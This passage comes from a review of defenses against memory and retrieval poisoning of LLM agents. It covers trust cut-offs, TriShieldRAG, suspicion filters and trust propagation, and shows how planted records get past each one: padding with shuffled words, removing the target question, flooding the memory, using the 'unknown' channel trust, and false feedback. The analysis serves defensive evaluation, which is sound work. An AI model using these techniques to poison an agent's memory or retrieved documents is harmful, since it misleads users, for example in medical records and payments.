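Nobody has tested this design on Aegis, and the published numbers suggest two problems. Planted exchanges cut accuracy to 0.300 while taking only three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. They were also more similar to the questions than the honest evidence was, so if both were untrusted, the planted text would take the reserved places first. Limiting each writer to one place would help until the attacker opened more accounts.

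### Cut-offs that reject everything or nothing

A cut-off is simpler than a weight, but it needs scores that separate good records from bad ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a cut-off on an agent that answers questions from health records. They sent it 101 malicious queries meant to make it store rules such as using patient B's records when someone asks about patient A.

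Each candidate memory got a trust score from 0 to 1. The score combined an LLM's judgement of the agent's output with other checks, including a search for phrases typical of the attack. In each run, the same model was both the agent and the judge.

With GPT-4o mini, no candidate scored above 0.4, so the system rejected all 23, including the honest ones, and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poison. A second cut-off of 0.5 at retrieval would have removed none of them.

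Calibrating the thresholds better, as the team recommends, couldn't have fixed the Gemini run, because the accepted poison and the accepted honest memories had identical scores. The score even used the dataset's correct answers, which an agent working in a hospital wouldn't have. Both models are now old and the team ran each only once, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

A fixed cut-off for personalised PageRank scores also becomes stricter as the graph grows. The scores add up to 1, so at most 100 nodes can score 0.01 or more. A cut-off of 0.01 might suit a memory with fifty relations, but it would reject nearly everything in one with fifty thousand. If the system instead keeps a fixed percentage of relations, an attacker can flood the memory with worthless ones so that everything ranked above them is accepted.

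### TriShieldRAG's blind spot

Combining several signals in one score doesn't necessarily make a cut-off safer. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe a defense for document retrieval with three layers. It screens the text of each document, drops documents with low trust, and has three LLMs from different companies vote on the answer. The trust score is

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

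and the system drops anything below 0.35. Provenance is 1 for curated sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for sources labelled as poisoned. Consistency measures how much of a document's vocabulary also appears in the other retrieved documents.

The team tested the defense on 100 questions over 2.68 million passages, with five planted documents per question. Attack success fell from 79% to 1%. Almost all of that drop came from the text screen, which penalises documents that contain the user's question word for word, as the planted ones did. When the team left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title, all 500 planted documents passed the screen. Attack success was then 62% with the defense and 56% without it. On another question set, it was 85% with the defense and 86% without it.

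The remaining layers failed together because they all depended on the same retrieved documents. Planted documents repeat one claim, so they resemble each other and score well on consistency. Mohanty and colleagues expected this to favour the attacker only when most of the documents were planted. On three collections, they measured the turning point at 21%, 25% and 56% planted documents. On the first two, two planted documents out of five are enough.

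The trust score failed even though the experiment labelled every planted document as poisoned. The formula still allows a document with that label to score up to 0.595, far above the cut-off. The vote among the three LLMs didn't help either. They agreed most when all five documents were planted, and 99% of those attacks succeeded.

If the LLMs disagree, the system discards the documents with the lowest trust and searches again. Even with no planted documents, it discarded a genuine one on 11 of 100 questions.

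These tests give a rough idea of how often attacks would still succeed under a cap on untrusted documents. With the text screen bypassed, attacks succeeded 13% of the time when one of five documents was planted and 42% of the time when two were.

### Good rankings with bad cut-offs

A score can rank records almost correctly and still fail as a cut-off. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested ten filters against planted documents in four collections. The filters screen for suspicious text and don't propagate trust, but the problem applies to any score with a fixed threshold.

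The paper measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted document looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. On medical documents, the paper's own filter scored 1.000 and missed no planted documents. Padding the planted documents to normal length with shuffled words lowered AUROC only to 0.953, but the filter then missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold.

The filter had learned to score short documents as suspicious. Padding the planted documents lowered their suspicion scores until nearly all of them fell below the threshold, although most still scored higher than the clean documents. A new threshold that rejected 5% of clean documents would have cut the misses to 32.1%, but an operator could set it only after noticing that the old threshold had stopped working.

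Part of the problem was this particular model, since another type of model with the same inputs missed none of the padded documents. But when Kumar and Sahaym removed the target question from the planted passages in a general-knowledge collection, the published filter RAGuard got worse at both ranking and deciding. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its misses rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Each result comes from only 40 test questions, and they tested their own re-implementation of RAGuard.

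### Who looks after the seeds?

Karunanidhi, Mohanty and colleagues, and Kumar and Sahaym all tested with correct labels for every source. In trust propagation, whoever chooses the seeds has to judge which sources to trust and keep those judgments current. Someone who knows how travel approval works has to confirm the Lisbon policy, then check it again when the approver changes or the document gets a new owner. Otherwise the policy stays trusted even if it is no longer reliable. User ratings spread the work over more people, but Li and Chen describe them as costly to collect.

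If new sources start with no trust, as in EigenTrust, a new employee's correct report gets no weight, but starting them with a medium score lets attackers in. Aegis gives an unknown channel a trust of 0.5, only 0.2 below the user's own conversations. Even with the higher trust weight, text from that channel outranks those conversations if its similarity is more than 0.35 × 0.2 / 0.45 = 0.156 higher, about half of what the planted text gained. An attacker whose messages arrived as "unknown" instead of "untrusted" could probably get past the defense.

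A poisoned seed does more harm than a bad link. By the leak formula for link farms, an attacker who takes over one of 20 equally weighted seeds can hold at least 5% of all trust without any attack edges. With 200 seeds, this falls to 0.5%, but someone has to vet ten times as many seeds. TriShieldRAG has a similar weakness. A document from a curated source scores at least 0.45, so the trust cut-off can never remove it. Mohanty and colleagues present this as protection for honest documents, but it also protects documents from a hijacked source.

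Planted feedback can also turn the system against honest sources. Kumar and Sahaym simulated a trust record that a reviewer updates after judging each document from a source. They calculated how many confirmed poisonings it takes before a source with a long clean record has no more trust than a newcomer, and what share of false verdicts does the same to an honest source:

| Assumed share of documents that are poisoned | Confirmed poisonings needed | False verdicts needed |
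|---|---|---|
| 34.3% | 19 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 3 | 1.3% |

If a system reacts quickly to a source that turns bad, an attacker can also easily use it against an honest source. With the settings in the second row, corrupting one verdict in 75 would erase a good source's advantage.

### What a test should report

A memory that stores nothing scores well on attack success rate because it contains no poison, as happened with GPT-4o mini's health-record memory. The rate also doesn't count attacks that displace the correct record without getting the agent to repeat the false one.

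Karunanidhi suggests reporting the share of the memory's normal accuracy that remains under attack. This was 35% for the undefended memory and 56% with the higher trust weight. But accuracy doesn't distinguish a false answer from "I don't know", and that difference matters a great deal for a drug dose or a payment. A useful report therefore gives the attack success rate as well as accuracy with and without an attack, each with the defense on and off. It should also include a test where only an untrusted source has the right answer. This needn't be expensive, since Karunanidhi's four extra runs cost $11.22 in model fees.

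Readers also need to know how many honest records a defense's threshold rejects. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, 12 did not report this figure for the threshold they used. In their own tests, one filter missed less than 1% of planted financial documents but rejected two thirds of the clean ones. They recommend comparing filters at the same false-alarm rate and checking that altered poison is still retrieved, since an attack can't succeed without retrieval.

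Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found that an attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but under 7% when it already held six honest records. Testing on a nearly empty memory can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it would be against a memory with years of use.

Measured accuracy depends on how the answers are graded. Singh graded one memory system's answers twice, and they scored 32 out of 100 by strict word overlap but 60 with a lenient LLM judge. That gap is larger than the gain from many of the defenses described here, so a comparison between two defenses means little unless both were graded the same way.
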